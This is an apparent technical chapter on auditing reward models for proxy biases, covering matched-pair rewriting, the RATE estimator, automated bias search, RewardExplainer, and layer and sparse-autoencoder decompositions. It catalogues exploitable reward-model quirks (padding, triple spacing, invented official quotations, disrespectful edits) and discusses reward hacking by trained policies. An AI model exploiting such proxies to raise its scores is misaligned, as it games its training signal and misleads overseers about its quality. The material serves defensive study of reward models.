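Attribution produces a list of features that may move the score. To test one, an auditor changes that feature in a response, changes as little else as possible, and scores the response again.

Comparing existing responses is easier than rewriting them, but it doesn't show which attribute moves the score. Suppose negative film reviews contain more typos than positive ones. A reward model that penalizes typos and ignores sentiment will give the positive reviews a higher average score. More reviews won't fix this, because the extra negative reviews will have more typos too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) call this difference in averages the naive estimate in *RATE*. They found that on several leading reward models it differed substantially from an estimate based on rewriting.

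### Building matched pairs

For each prompt $x_i$, the auditor needs one response with the feature, $y_i^1$, and one without it, $y_i^0$. The effect of the feature is the average difference in score:

$$\Delta_i = r(x_i, y_i^1) - r(x_i, y_i^0), \qquad \bar\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i$$

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) calls $\bar\Delta$ the bias strength. The prompt-only shift $c(x)$ cancels in every term. The same pairs can supply the examples for a concept activation vector, a direction in the network's activations that represents the feature.

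A rewrite that tests the effect of confidence has to keep the content the same, which can be difficult. Changing "I think the capital of Australia is Canberra" to "The capital of Australia is Canberra" alters only the confidence. But changing "this drug may cause drowsiness" to "this drug will cause drowsiness" also changes the claim and makes it less accurate. A reward model could lower the score because of the inaccuracy, which would look like a penalty for confidence.

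Most additions make a response longer, so an auditor needs to control for length separately. The auditor can discard pairs whose lengths differ by more than a few percent, or make a third version that adds the same number of neutral words. A test of length itself should use a longer version that repeats the content without adding information.

Averaging over varied prompts can also hide a bias that is strong for one kind of request. Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting features on Skywork-V2-8B, then the top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The model favoured only bold text on 512 varied prompts, but it also strongly favoured lists on 64 requests for how-to guides.

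Auditors should also set aside some prompts before they look at any scores. If they test 20 irrelevant features at the 5 percent level, on average one will appear significant by chance. The usual remedy is to choose features and refine the rewriting instructions on one set of prompts, then measure the effects on another. The split has to be by prompt so that versions of the same response don't end up in both sets.

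### How many pairs

Let *s* be the standard deviation of the differences $\Delta_i$. With a reasonably large sample, the 95 percent interval for the effect is

$$\bar\Delta \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The ratio $\bar\Delta/s$ is a form of Cohen's *d*. It measures the effect in standard deviations, so effects can be compared across reward models with different scales. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size *d* at the 5 percent level, an auditor needs about $7.8/d^2$ pairs. That is about 30 pairs for *d* = 0.5, 200 for *d* = 0.2 and 780 for *d* = 0.1. If the auditor tests ten features at once and applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, the number of pairs needed for *d* = 0.2 rises to about 330. Several pairs made from one prompt are not independent, so the auditor should average them first or compute the interval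 by resampling whole prompts.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tests a reward model on an adequate sample of 1,000 prompts that the model had not seen in training. GPT-4.1-mini wrote similar responses to each prompt with and without the keyword "AI". Responses with the keyword scored 5.84 on average and those without it 5.23, and the version with the keyword scored higher in 76.9 percent of the pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the 95 percent interval for that win rate is roughly 74 to 80 percent.

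The default probes in reward-lens, the software library for examining reward models, show what happens with too few pairs. Nadaf reports these effect sizes, where a positive number means that the model scores the biased version higher:

| Bias | Pairs | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 | −1.13 | −0.02 |
| Confidence | 2 | −2.08 | +2.40 |
| Formatting | 2 | −0.95 | +0.91 |
| Sycophancy | 2 | −5.82 | −11.92 |
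| Repetition | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |

The infinities arise because a single pair has no spread, so the formula divides by zero. With two pairs, the multiplier in the 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 12.7, and the interval for a paired *d* extends 9 standard deviations either way. Even −5.82 would then be compatible with no effect, so two pairs can't establish that the two models treat confidence in opposite ways, as they appear to. Nadaf describes these probes as diagnostic rather than statistical and recommends 10 to 30 times as many pairs, with bootstrap intervals. For a bias with two pairs, that means 20 to 60, enough to detect effects of about 0.4 to 0.6 but not smaller ones.

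With a large sample, even a negligible effect becomes statistically significant, so it helps to compare the effect's size with the score gap between preferred and rejected responses. On helpfulness pairs in Nadaf's data, that gap averaged 6.4 for the Skywork model and 0.08 for ArmoRM.

### Rewriting twice

Auditors usually have a language model write the pairs, but language models change more than the instruction asks for. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change only one attribute, and it still corrected typos nearly every time. When the response was a question, GPT-4o sometimes answered it instead of rewriting it.

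Their correction, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite and leaves the original out. To derive it, let *W* be 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if not. Let *Z* stand for everything that the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic, and ξ for everything else that it may alter, such as typos. Suppose the score is a sum of two parts:

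$$r = f(W, Z) + g(\xi)$$

Take a response *y* that has the feature. The rewriter removes the feature and also replaces ξ with ξ′, giving *y*′. The difference between the original and the rewrite is

$$r(y) - r(y') = \big[f(1,Z) - f(0,Z)\big] + \big[g(\xi) - g(\xi')\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect that the auditor wants. The second is the value of the unrequested changes. It doesn't average out over many responses, because the rewriter tends to make the same kind of change each time. Now the rewriter puts the feature back, giving *y*″ with a new ξ″:

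$$r(y'') - r(y') = \big[f(1,Z) - f(0,Z)\big] + \big[g(\xi'') - g(\xi')\big]$$

If the rewriter's unrequested changes don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, then ξ′ and ξ″ come from the same distribution, and the second bracket averages to zero. For a response that starts without the feature, the order of subtraction is reversed and the estimate is $r(y') - r(y'')$. RATE averages these differences within each group and then weights the two groups by size. The group averages are worth reporting separately, since removing a feature from responses that have it may change the score more or less than adding it to responses that lack it.

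In an example from Reber and colleagues, the feature is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect the score. To create a false correlation, they put typos into 30 percent of the words, but only in reviews that start with a vowel.

| | Starts with a vowel, has typos | Starts with a consonant |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −7.6 | −5.2 |
| Rewrite (feature switched) | −5.6 | −5.2 |
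| Rewrite of the rewrite (feature restored) | −5.6 | −5.1 |

- The naive estimate is −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4.
- A single rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for the first review and −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 for the second, an average of −1.0.
- RATE gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 and −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1, an average of −0.05.

The first two estimates suggest that the reward model penalizes opening vowels, but it actually penalizes typos. In the full experiment, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the team added typos, while RATE stayed close to zero. In another test, the team used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and estimated the effect of length on its scores for 9,374 reviews. RATE again stayed near zero, however strongly length correlated with positive sentiment.

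The derivation assumes that the score is a sum of separate effects, but the invented reward from the attribution examples, $r = 0.8L + 1.0C + 0.5LC$, also has an interaction term. Suppose a short wrong answer (*L* = 0, *C* = 0) becomes correct whenever the rewriter changes its length. Lengthening the original without correcting it would add 0.8. A single rewrite gives an estimate of 2.3 − 0 = 2.3. RATE gives 2.3 − 1.0 = 1.3, which is much closer but still wrong for the original, because it measures the effect of length on the corrected answer. The other assumption can also fail, since a rewriter may drop a caveat when it shortens a response, then add something else when it lengthens the response again.

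Two checks catch some of these failures. The first is to compare the scores of the twice-rewritten responses with those of the originals. If they differ, the rewriter is changing more than the feature. The second is to read a sample of the rewrites. Reber and colleagues found that asking for a negative version of a neutral question about folding clothes produced phrases such as "frustratingly square". They dropped datasets where the attribute made no sense.

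On real reward models, RATE gave much smaller effects than the naive method for length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues concluded that much of the reported length bias may be an artefact of naive evaluation. One reward model built to reduce length bias improved on its predecessor by less than the naive estimate suggested, and it may have begun to penalise complexity. However, Fein and colleagues still found length bias in their controlled tests. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 on rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice.

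### Testing fifteen preset attributes

An average effect doesn't show whether a feature can change which response wins. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* tests this with a fixed list of 15 attributes: avoiding the question, appropriateness, assertiveness, clarity, coherence, complexity, correctness, engagement, harmlessness, helpfulness, informativeness, neutrality, relevance, sensitivity and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in both responses, then edits around those words to make the winning response worse on that attribute and the losing one better. The researchers call an edit a counterfactual if it reverses the ranking and a semifactual if it doesn't. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of comparisons in which its edit reverses the ranking.

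The targeted edits reversed more rankings than random edits by GPT-4o. In comparisons about helpfulness, targeted edits produced counterfactuals for both responses 80 percent of the time, against 21 percent for random edits. On a dataset with much longer responses, the figures were 33 and 4 percent.

The method also passed a check on a model with known training data. Of three small open reward models, the one trained on harmlessness data was the most sensitive to harmlessness, sensitivity, neutrality and avoiding the question. But it scored edited answers to a question about betting on dog fights oddly. The winning answer, which declined to help, scored higher when the edit made it disrespectful to the user, and the losing answer scored higher when the edit added tips for spotting winning dogs. The researchers also found the preference for disrespectful edits in two larger models with 8 billion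 parameters each.

Flip rates are easy to misread because whether a ranking flips depends on the original score gap. An edit that moves the score by 1 point reverses a lead of 0.5 but not a lead of 5. A model may therefore have a higher flip rate on every attribute only because it gives the two responses closer scores. The semifactual category also mixes edits that moved the score a little in the expected direction with edits that moved it the wrong way. Auditors should therefore keep the raw score changes. Each edit is also a single rewrite, so the typo problem applies to it.

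### Searching for proxies that nobody listed

All these tests start from a feature that somebody has thought of. Wang and colleagues automated the search for others. They define a bias as a feature that raises the reward model's score on average while a trusted judge, in their case Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it more than half the time. The search has four steps:

1. Sample responses to prompts on one topic, score them, and ask a language model which features are more common in the high-scoring ones. The instruction does not mention bias, so that the model doesn't just list well-known biases.
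2. Have a language model rewrite responses with and without each feature, and measure the reward model's and the judge's preferences.
3. Keep the candidates with the best combinations of high reward and low approval from the judge, ask a language model for variations on them, and return to step 2.
4. Test the survivors on new prompts with rewriters from three different companies, and apply the Bonferroni correction. A bias that appears with all three is less likely to be a quirk of one rewriter.

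The team ran this on Skywork-V2-8B with 20 topics. After a manual check, it tested 17 candidates from 7 topics on a final set of unseen prompts, and 10 of them held up for both the reward model and the judge.

The strangest confirmed bias was that the reward model gave higher scores to answers about politics when they had three spaces between words. The search found this by accident, starting from a typo in one sampled response. The first candidate, "contains minor spelling errors", lowered the score (−0.40), and the next, repeated words, lowered it further (−0.76). A variation on repeated words, extra spacing between words, raised the score by 0.91. The first two candidates had stayed in the search because the judge also rated them poorly, so they were still among the best available combinations of reward score and judge rating.

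The search also found that the model favoured invented quotations from officials in answers about events that never happened. The researchers suspected a broader bias and tested for it by asking the rewriter to add plausible false details. These details raised the score by 2.52, with a margin of 0.51, but the judge preferred the version with them only 15.6 percent of the time. An automatic search may therefore find only a narrow case of a broader bias, so someone should read the pairs and test the general version.

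To see what the search would miss, Wang and colleagues added artificial bonuses for three known features to a reward model's scores. The first step could still propose the right feature when random noise nearly hid the bonus, but it did much worse when almost all or almost none of the sampled responses had the feature. A proxy that no sampled response contains will not appear in the first round, though later variations may reach it, as they did with the triple spaces. A policy trained on the model may also never write triple spaces, and the researchers acknowledge that it might not learn such biases.

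### Scoring every one-word answer

If answers are only one token long, an auditor can score every possible answer and skip the proposal step. Christian and colleagues did this for the question about the greatest thing ever and got very different rankings from two models by the same developer. One put "LOVE" first and ranked slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The other ranked "freedom" and "opportunity" near the top and fragments of computer code at the bottom. The researchers interpreted the first ranking as a trace of harmlessness training and the second as a trace of helpfulness training.

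They also compared the models with people. On a public website, 12,515 volunteers had ranked about 7,500 things, people and concepts by comparing them in pairs. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders) was 0.29 between a model and the volunteers and 0.55 between two models. "Black people" ranked about 200th among the volunteers and about 6,600th on average across the models. The volunteers are not a representative sample, but a gap that large is a reason to test the models on matched pairs that differ only in the group they mention.

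The gradient-guided search for longer answers quickly produced text unlike ordinary writing. On one small model, the best single token scored 4.6. The best three-token answer the search found was two asterisks, which open bold text, followed by "LIFE.", and it scored 9.4. Many of the best longer strings were ungrammatical and contained emojis.

Some of these preferences come from the language model that developers start with. Christian and colleagues found that two reward models built on the same base model ranked tokens more similarly than their leaderboard positions would predict. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports significant differences in the values favoured by ten open reward models. An auditor can therefore start by checking for faults already known in other reward models built on the same base.

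### RewardExplainer and the two-way test

*RewardExplainer* (He et al.) explains a reward model's comparisons in sentences and uses the model's scores to improve those explanations. Given a prompt and two responses, the explainer writes short "mechanisms", each naming one behaviour that the higher-scored response shows more strongly. A language model then edits both responses. The add test puts the behaviour into the lower-scored response, which should raise its score. The remove test takes it out of the higher-scored response, which should lower its score. A mechanism passes if both scores move in the expected direction, by any amount.

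The explainer itself is a small language model with 4 to 12 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate explanations that GPT-4o had written for 4,825 pairs. He and colleagues then had it propose mechanisms for about 4,000 more pairs, ran both tests on the proposals, and trained it to prefer those that passed over those that failed. They evaluated it on 300 new pairs, with three mechanisms for each:

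| Reward model | Contrastive explanations | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21.1% | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

Imitation alone reached only 32.3 percent on FsfairX, so the improvement came from the feedback. Three training runs on RM-Mistral averaged 43.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

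On FsfairX, 48.4 percent of the mechanisms passed both the add and remove tests, so more than half failed at least one. The separate pass rates were 65.3 percent for adding and 58.6 percent for removing. These figures imply that 16.9 percent passed only the add test, 10.1 percent passed only the remove test and 24.6 percent failed both.

A mechanism that fails this test may still be real. The higher-scored response may show the behaviour in several places, so that removing one instance leaves the score unchanged. The editor may also improve the grammar while removing the behaviour, which raises the score. RewardExplainer makes only one rewrite in each direction, so it has no protection against these errors.

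Some false mechanisms pass too. If edits moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of the mechanisms would pass both tests. If every true mechanism passes and a quarter of the false ones do, about 31 percent of RewardExplainer's mechanisms on FsfairX are true, and about 14 percent of GPT-4o's. This model is crude, but it shows that a single pass is weak evidence.

In one of He and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scored answer confusingly suggests that cattle have wings. The mechanism being tested is answering directly before giving context, so the edit adds "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rises from 0.3 to 3.0. The edit made the answer more correct as well as more direct, so the test can't show which change raised the score.

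In an audit, a mechanism found in one comparison is a hypothesis, and a failed test does not rule it out. When the same behaviour appears across many comparisons, the auditor can define it as a feature, build a few hundred matched pairs on new prompts, rewrite them twice, and report the effect with an interval. The auditor can also run the add and remove tests on deliberately irrelevant mechanisms to estimate the pass rate expected by chance.

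### Six proxies and a repair by fine-tuning

He and colleagues used the explainer to look for proxies in RM-Mistral-7B. They took 50 pairs and kept a mechanism only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human preference. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the remaining mechanisms, leaving six. The researchers illustrate each one by editing the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy", which was a reply to a user who had already given the relevant figures.

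| Proxy | Edit to the example answer |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the answer in a second sentence |
| Polished prestige style | Uses more formal words for the same claim |
| Contextual mirroring | Restates the user's own figures first |
| Scope broadening | Mentions other metrics that the user didn't ask about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Changes "can expect" to "should expect" |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds a confidence level of 80 to 90 percent |

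A reward model's disagreement with one human label is weak evidence that the model is wrong, since people often pick the worse response. The last proxy exaggerates a useful habit. Stating uncertainty helps when the numbers have a basis, but nothing in the user's question supports a confidence of 80 to 90 percent. A repair that made the reward model penalize all stated uncertainty would create a new fault.

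To repair each reward model, the team made new training pairs. For each proxy found in the model, GPT-4o inserted the proxy into the rejected response of up to 500 existing preference pairs and left the chosen response unchanged. A second call to GPT-4o checked that the proxy was present only in the rejected response and that the chosen response was still better. Between 528 and 811 pairs passed for each reward model. The team mixed them with an equal number of ordinary pairs and fine-tuned the model on the mixture. As a control, they fine-tuned the model on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary.

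They then measured accuracy on RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench, which test for reward hacking and related biases, and on JudgeBench, a test of general judgement:

| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | none | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | pairs with proxies | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral | none | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
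| | ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | pairs with proxies | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | none | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| | ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | pairs with proxies | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

Without the control, the proxies would seem to explain much more of the improvement on RewardHackBench than they do. The control's ordinary pairs produced 4.6 of the 7.6 points gained on FsfairX and 6.0 of the 8.5 on RM-Mistral, and the targeted pairs added only about 3 and 2.5 points more. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs added 5.3 and 4.4 points over the control. The Skywork model hardly changed on either benchmark, and its accuracy on sycophantic responses fell from 79.5 to 77.1 percent. GPT-4o both wrote and checked the new pairs, so any flaw it could not detect in its own edits would have gone into the training data.

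## Decomposing the score at the reward head

Matched pairs show whether a feature moves the score, but not how the network produces the effect. An auditor who has the weights can investigate this by splitting the score into terms. Because the reward head is linear, any decomposition of the hidden state *h* into a sum also decomposes the score, $w_r\cdot h + b$, into a sum. The terms can be the outputs of layers, directions from a learned dictionary or, in some models, ratings with names such as "helpfulness". The arithmetic is easy to check, but it is harder to show that a large term matters to the score or that a term measures what its name suggests.

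### Splitting the score by layer

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms one token's vector at a time. Both parts add their output to the token's vector without erasing what was there before. After *L* layers, the vector at the last token is therefore a sum:

$$h = e + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\big(a_\ell + m_\ell\big)$$

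Here *e* is the token's embedding, $a_\ell$ is the attention output of layer ℓ and $m_\ell$ is its MLP output. Taking the dot product with $w_r$ splits the score in the same way:

$$r = w_r\cdot e + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\big(w_r\cdot a_\ell + w_r\cdot m_\ell\big) + b$$

A model with 32 layers has 65 terms besides the constant *b*: one for the embedding, 32 for attention and 32 for the MLPs. Each of these terms is its component's attribution. To compare two responses to one prompt, the auditor subtracts term by term, and *b* cancels.

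Most models also normalize the vector before it reaches the head. Models built on Llama divide it by *s*, the root-mean-square size of its entries, and multiply each entry by a learned constant. The constants can be folded into $w_r$, which leaves

$$r = \frac{1}{s}\Big[w_r\cdot e + \sum_{\ell}\big(w_r\cdot a_\ell + w_r\cdot m_\ell\big)\Big] + b$$

The split is still exact if the auditor divides each response's terms by that response's own *s*. Nadaf's reward-lens library leaves the normalization out of its projections, so its terms are on a different scale from the real score, which can distort comparisons between responses. Suppose a layer's output projects to 10 in both responses, but *s* is 2 for one and 2.5 for the other. The layer then contributes 5 points to one score and 4 to the other, a difference of 1 that the unscaled terms would not show.

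### The reward lens

The reward lens applies the same projection partway through the network. It takes the running vector $h^{(\ell)}$ after layer ℓ and computes $w_r\cdot h^{(\ell)} + b$, as if the network stopped there. To compare two responses, the auditor plots the difference between their values at each layer.

A one-layer network with a two-dimensional hidden state is enough to show the calculation. Let $w_r = (2, -1)$, $b = 0$ and $s = 1$. Both responses end with the same end-of-turn token, so that token's embedding is identical in both.

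| Component | Preferred: output | Projected on $w_r$ | Rejected: output | Projected on $w_r$ | Contribution to gap | Lens gap so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention | (1, −1) | 3 | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| MLP | (2, 1) | 3 | (1, 2) | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Sum | (4, 1) | 7 | (3, 4) | 2 | 5 | |

The preferred response scores 7 and the rejected one 2. The MLP contributes 3 points of the 5-point difference, and attention contributes the other 2.

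Nadaf summarizes each lens curve by the depth at which the gap first reaches half its final value. In the example, this happens only after the MLP. He ran the lens on about 695 pairs per model from the RewardBench benchmark (200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity). The category averages were 0.90 to 0.93 of the way through the network on the Skywork model and 0.64 to 0.78 on ArmoRM, where the depth varied much more from pair to pair.

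Earlier layers may hold information about quality even when the depth is late, because the lens detects only what already lies along $w_r$. The information may lie in another direction, which later layers then turn towards $w_r$.

### Activation patching

Attribution measures what a component adds directly to the final vector. A component can also affect the score indirectly, by changing the inputs to later components. Activation patching measures both effects together. The auditor runs the network on one response, replaces one component's output with its output on the other response, lets the remaining layers run as usual, and records the change in score.

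In the example, suppose the MLP's output depends only on the vector it receives. In the preferred run it receives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0) and outputs (2, 1). In the rejected run it receives (2, 2) and outputs (1, 2). If we patch the rejected run's attention output, (1, 1), into the preferred run, the MLP receives (2, 2) and outputs (1, 2). The final vector is then (3, 4), and the score falls from 7 to 2. Patching only the MLP's output gives a final vector of (3, 2) and a score of 4.

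| Component | Attribution to the gap | Fall in score when patched |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2 | 5 |
| MLP | 3 | 3 |

Attribution ranks the MLP first and patching ranks attention first. Both rankings are correct, because attention contributes 2 points directly and also supplies the information the MLP uses to add its 3. The MLP has the same value in both columns because no component comes after it. This will be useful for checking Nadaf's results.

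Noising patches activations from the rejected response into the run on the preferred response, which shows what the high score depends on. Denoising does the reverse, which shows what is enough to raise a low score. Zero ablation is a cruder form of patching that replaces a component's output with zeros. It needs no second response, but the later layers don't normally receive anything like those zeros.

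Any patch can create a combination of activations that no real text produces, and the resulting change in score may then be meaningless. The reward-lens library checks for this by calculating the patched activation's Mahalanobis distance, its distance from the average ordinary activation in units of normal variation, and flagging anything above 2. That threshold suits a single number, but in 4,096 dimensions an ordinary activation from a Gaussian distribution lies about √4096 = 64 units from the average, so the published formula would flag nearly every ordinary activation. An auditor should set the threshold from ordinary activations that were not used to estimate the average and variation.

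### The gap between attribution and patching

The last MLP layers dominate the attributions in both of Nadaf's models. The MLP of layer 31, the last layer, ranked among the ten largest terms in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. In the Skywork model, the MLPs just before it were almost as consistent. ArmoRM's attributions varied more below the last layer, and its layer 12 MLP ranked in the top ten in 139 of 200 safety pairs.

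Nadaf then patched all 64 attention and MLP components in the noising direction and calculated the rank correlation between the size of each component's attribution and the size of its patching effect. A value of 1 would mean the two methods rank the components identically.

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 (*p* = 0.0002) | −0.282 (*p* = 0.024) |
| Correctness | −0.255 (*p* = 0.042) | +0.125 (*p* = 0.325) |
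| Safety | −0.067 (*p* = 0.598) | +0.075 (*p* = 0.556) |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Nadaf concludes that linear attribution does not predict causal importance, and that auditors must use patching to support causal claims. The advice is sound, but Nadaf's numbers are weak evidence for it.

Each row is one pair of responses. The lens and attribution results used 695 pairs per model, but the patching comparison used only the first pair in each of three categories, a limitation Nadaf acknowledges. The *p*-values treat the 64 components as the sample, so they describe a pattern within one pair and don't show that another pair would give the same result. The sample is small because a full pass of patches took about 30 minutes per pair, so 695 pairs would take two weeks on one GPU. The results also depend on the type of correlation. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the Pearson correlation was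 +0.42 (*p* = 0.0005), probably because of one or two extreme components.

The three largest patching effects on Skywork's helpfulness pair were in early layers: 30.31 for the MLP of layer 0, 11.53 for the MLP of layer 1 and 6.09 for the attention of layer 0. These effects are large because the first layer's output at each position depends heavily on the word there. Patching it along the whole text therefore replaces most of the input, and puts the twentieth word of one response where the twentieth word of the other should be. If the patch had simply turned the preferred response into the rejected one, the score would have fallen by the gap between them, which averaged 6.4 for helpfulness pairs. A change nearly five times that size suggests that the patch garbled the text, so it does not show that layer 0 determines what is helpful.

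The near-zero patching effects that Nadaf reports for the late MLPs are harder to accept. The MLP of layer 31 had an attribution of 5.60, the largest on that pair. He explains the small effects by redundancy, meaning that parallel paths compensate when a late MLP changes. But no attention or MLP layer follows layer 31, so apart from the normalization, patching that MLP's output at the last token must change the score by its attribution to the gap, as in the worked example.

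The most likely cause of the near-zero effects is that the library copies activations only at positions that both responses share. If the preferred response is longer, the patch never reaches its last token, which is the only one the head scores, so patching the last MLP has no effect. If the preferred response is shorter, its last token receives an activation from the middle of the other response. Another possibility is that 5.60 is the layer's contribution to one response instead of to the gap, in which case a similar contribution to the other response could cancel it. Either way, the near-zero effects do not show that the late MLPs are unimportant.

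Attribution and patching should disagree about early layers, because only patching includes indirect effects, but agree about the last one. Nadaf's data can't show how large the disagreement is in between. A fairer test would use a few hundred matched pairs of responses with the same number of tokens, such as pairs that differ only in that one response uses "probably" and the other "certainly". Positions would then line up, the patch would carry only the difference in confidence, and a sudden rise in the patching effect would show where in the network that difference starts to matter.

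### Splitting the hidden state into features

A layer does many things at once, so knowing that layer 31 added 5 points doesn't tell an auditor whether the points were for accuracy or length. Sparse autoencoders offer a finer split. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \varepsilon$$

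The $d_i$ are the dictionary directions, usually called features. The numbers $f_i$ show how active each one is, and most are zero. In the common TopK design, the network keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero. The vector $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a constant, and ε is the part of *h* that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Projecting on $w_r$ gives

$$r = \sum_i f_i\,(w_r\cdot d_i) + w_r\cdot b_{\mathrm{dec}} + b + w_r\cdot\varepsilon$$

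so each feature has a fixed weight, $w_r\cdot d_i$, which the auditor can compute without running the model on any text. A feature with a positive weight raises the score whenever it is active. Its contribution to a gap is its weight times the difference in its activation, so a feature with a huge weight that almost never activates contributes little. To name a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most, or ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common.

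The formula holds only for an autoencoder trained on the final hidden state. At an earlier layer, $w_r\cdot d_i$ has the same limitation as the reward lens, because it ignores everything that later layers do with the feature.

The last term, $w_r\cdot\varepsilon$, is the reconstruction error in the score, and it can be large even when the autoencoder looks accurate. Suppose *h* has length 50 and ε has length 5, so the autoencoder misses only 1 percent of the squared length. If $w_r$ has length 1, the missing part can still be worth up to 5 points in either direction for each response. Ordinary training gives no special weight to errors along $w_r$. An auditor should therefore report how well the features reproduce the score gaps of new pairs, Δ*r*:

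$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta r - \Delta\hat r)}{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta r)}$$

where $\Delta\hat r$ is the gap computed from the features alone. If this share is 0.6, a proxy could be hiding in the other 40 percent. Nadaf's library can compute the feature weights, but he lists the experiment itself as future work, including whether a small set of features accounts for most of the score.

### Features from data, from policies and by design

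*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter reward model to find the features most responsible for raising and lowering its score. Three later projects each changed the method, which affects what an auditor can conclude from their results.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations from three quarters of the way through each network. They ranked the features by how differently they activate on the two sides of a comparison:

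$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

Here $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the feature's total activation on chosen and rejected responses, and *C* is a constant that stops rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the top-ranked features for relevance to safety, and 32 received the highest rating. On 500 random features, its ratings exactly matched those of human annotators more than 80 percent of the time.

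The team then used the 32 features to choose training pairs. Flipping the labels of the pairs with the strongest safety signal and retraining made the reward model substantially worse on safety, with very little effect on general chat. Removing the pairs with the weakest signal improved safety. The features therefore identify the data that teaches a reward model about safety, but they don't decompose the score, because the ranking never uses $w_r$. A feature can differ sharply between chosen and rejected responses and have no effect on the score.

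The top-ranked feature also shows why auditors should not rely on feature names. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful material, but its $s_i$ is +0.59, so by the formula it was more active in the chosen, safer responses. Either the published value is an absolute value, or the feature also responds to something else, such as refusals that mention the harm.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, reconstruct the reward using only samples from a policy before and after RLHF. They train a network of about 98 million parameters to distinguish the trained policy's response from four responses by the original policy. If the trained policy follows the standard formula from the first section, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, the optimal scores for this task equal the reward, up to a scale and the usual prompt-dependent shift. In tests with five known reward models,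 the reconstructed scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the original scores and agreed with them on 84 to 88 percent of comparisons.

They then trained an autoencoder on the new network's final hidden state and added the error in the score to its loss:

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\,(w_r\cdot h - w_r\cdot\hat h)^2$$

This is the right correction for errors along $w_r$, though Beigi and colleagues do not report how much error remained. To find proxies, they took examples of known reward hacking, in which a response scores highly without being good, and looked for features whose contribution was at least two standard deviations above normal. For a length bias they found 22 features, which GPT-4o's descriptions linked to verbose elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. The total contribution of these features separated hacked responses from others with an AUROC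 of 0.88, meaning a random hacked response had a larger total than a random normal one 88 percent of the time. A simple rule based on the known bias had an AUROC of 0.79.

The examples had already been selected for the length problem, so this result shows that the method can break a known bias into parts. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that needing 100 to 500 such examples limits the method for unexpected proxies. The method also can't find a proxy that the original reward model has but the policy never exploited, because it reconstructs the reward model from the policy's behavior. When the reconstruction disagrees with the original, a feature may belong only to the reconstruction.

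Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid reconstruction altogether with a design they call SARM. They train an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discard all the later layers and the decoder, and put a new linear head directly on the feature activations:

$$r = \sum_i w_i\, z_i$$

In the version built on the 8-billion-parameter model, at most 192 of 65,536 features are active at once, so every score is exactly a sum of at most 192 terms. There is no error ε because the model never uses a reconstructed hidden state. This degree of transparency did not reduce accuracy on RewardBench 2, where this version scored 73.6, against 71.8 for the Skywork model and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. With random weights in place of the trained encoder, it scored 68.4.

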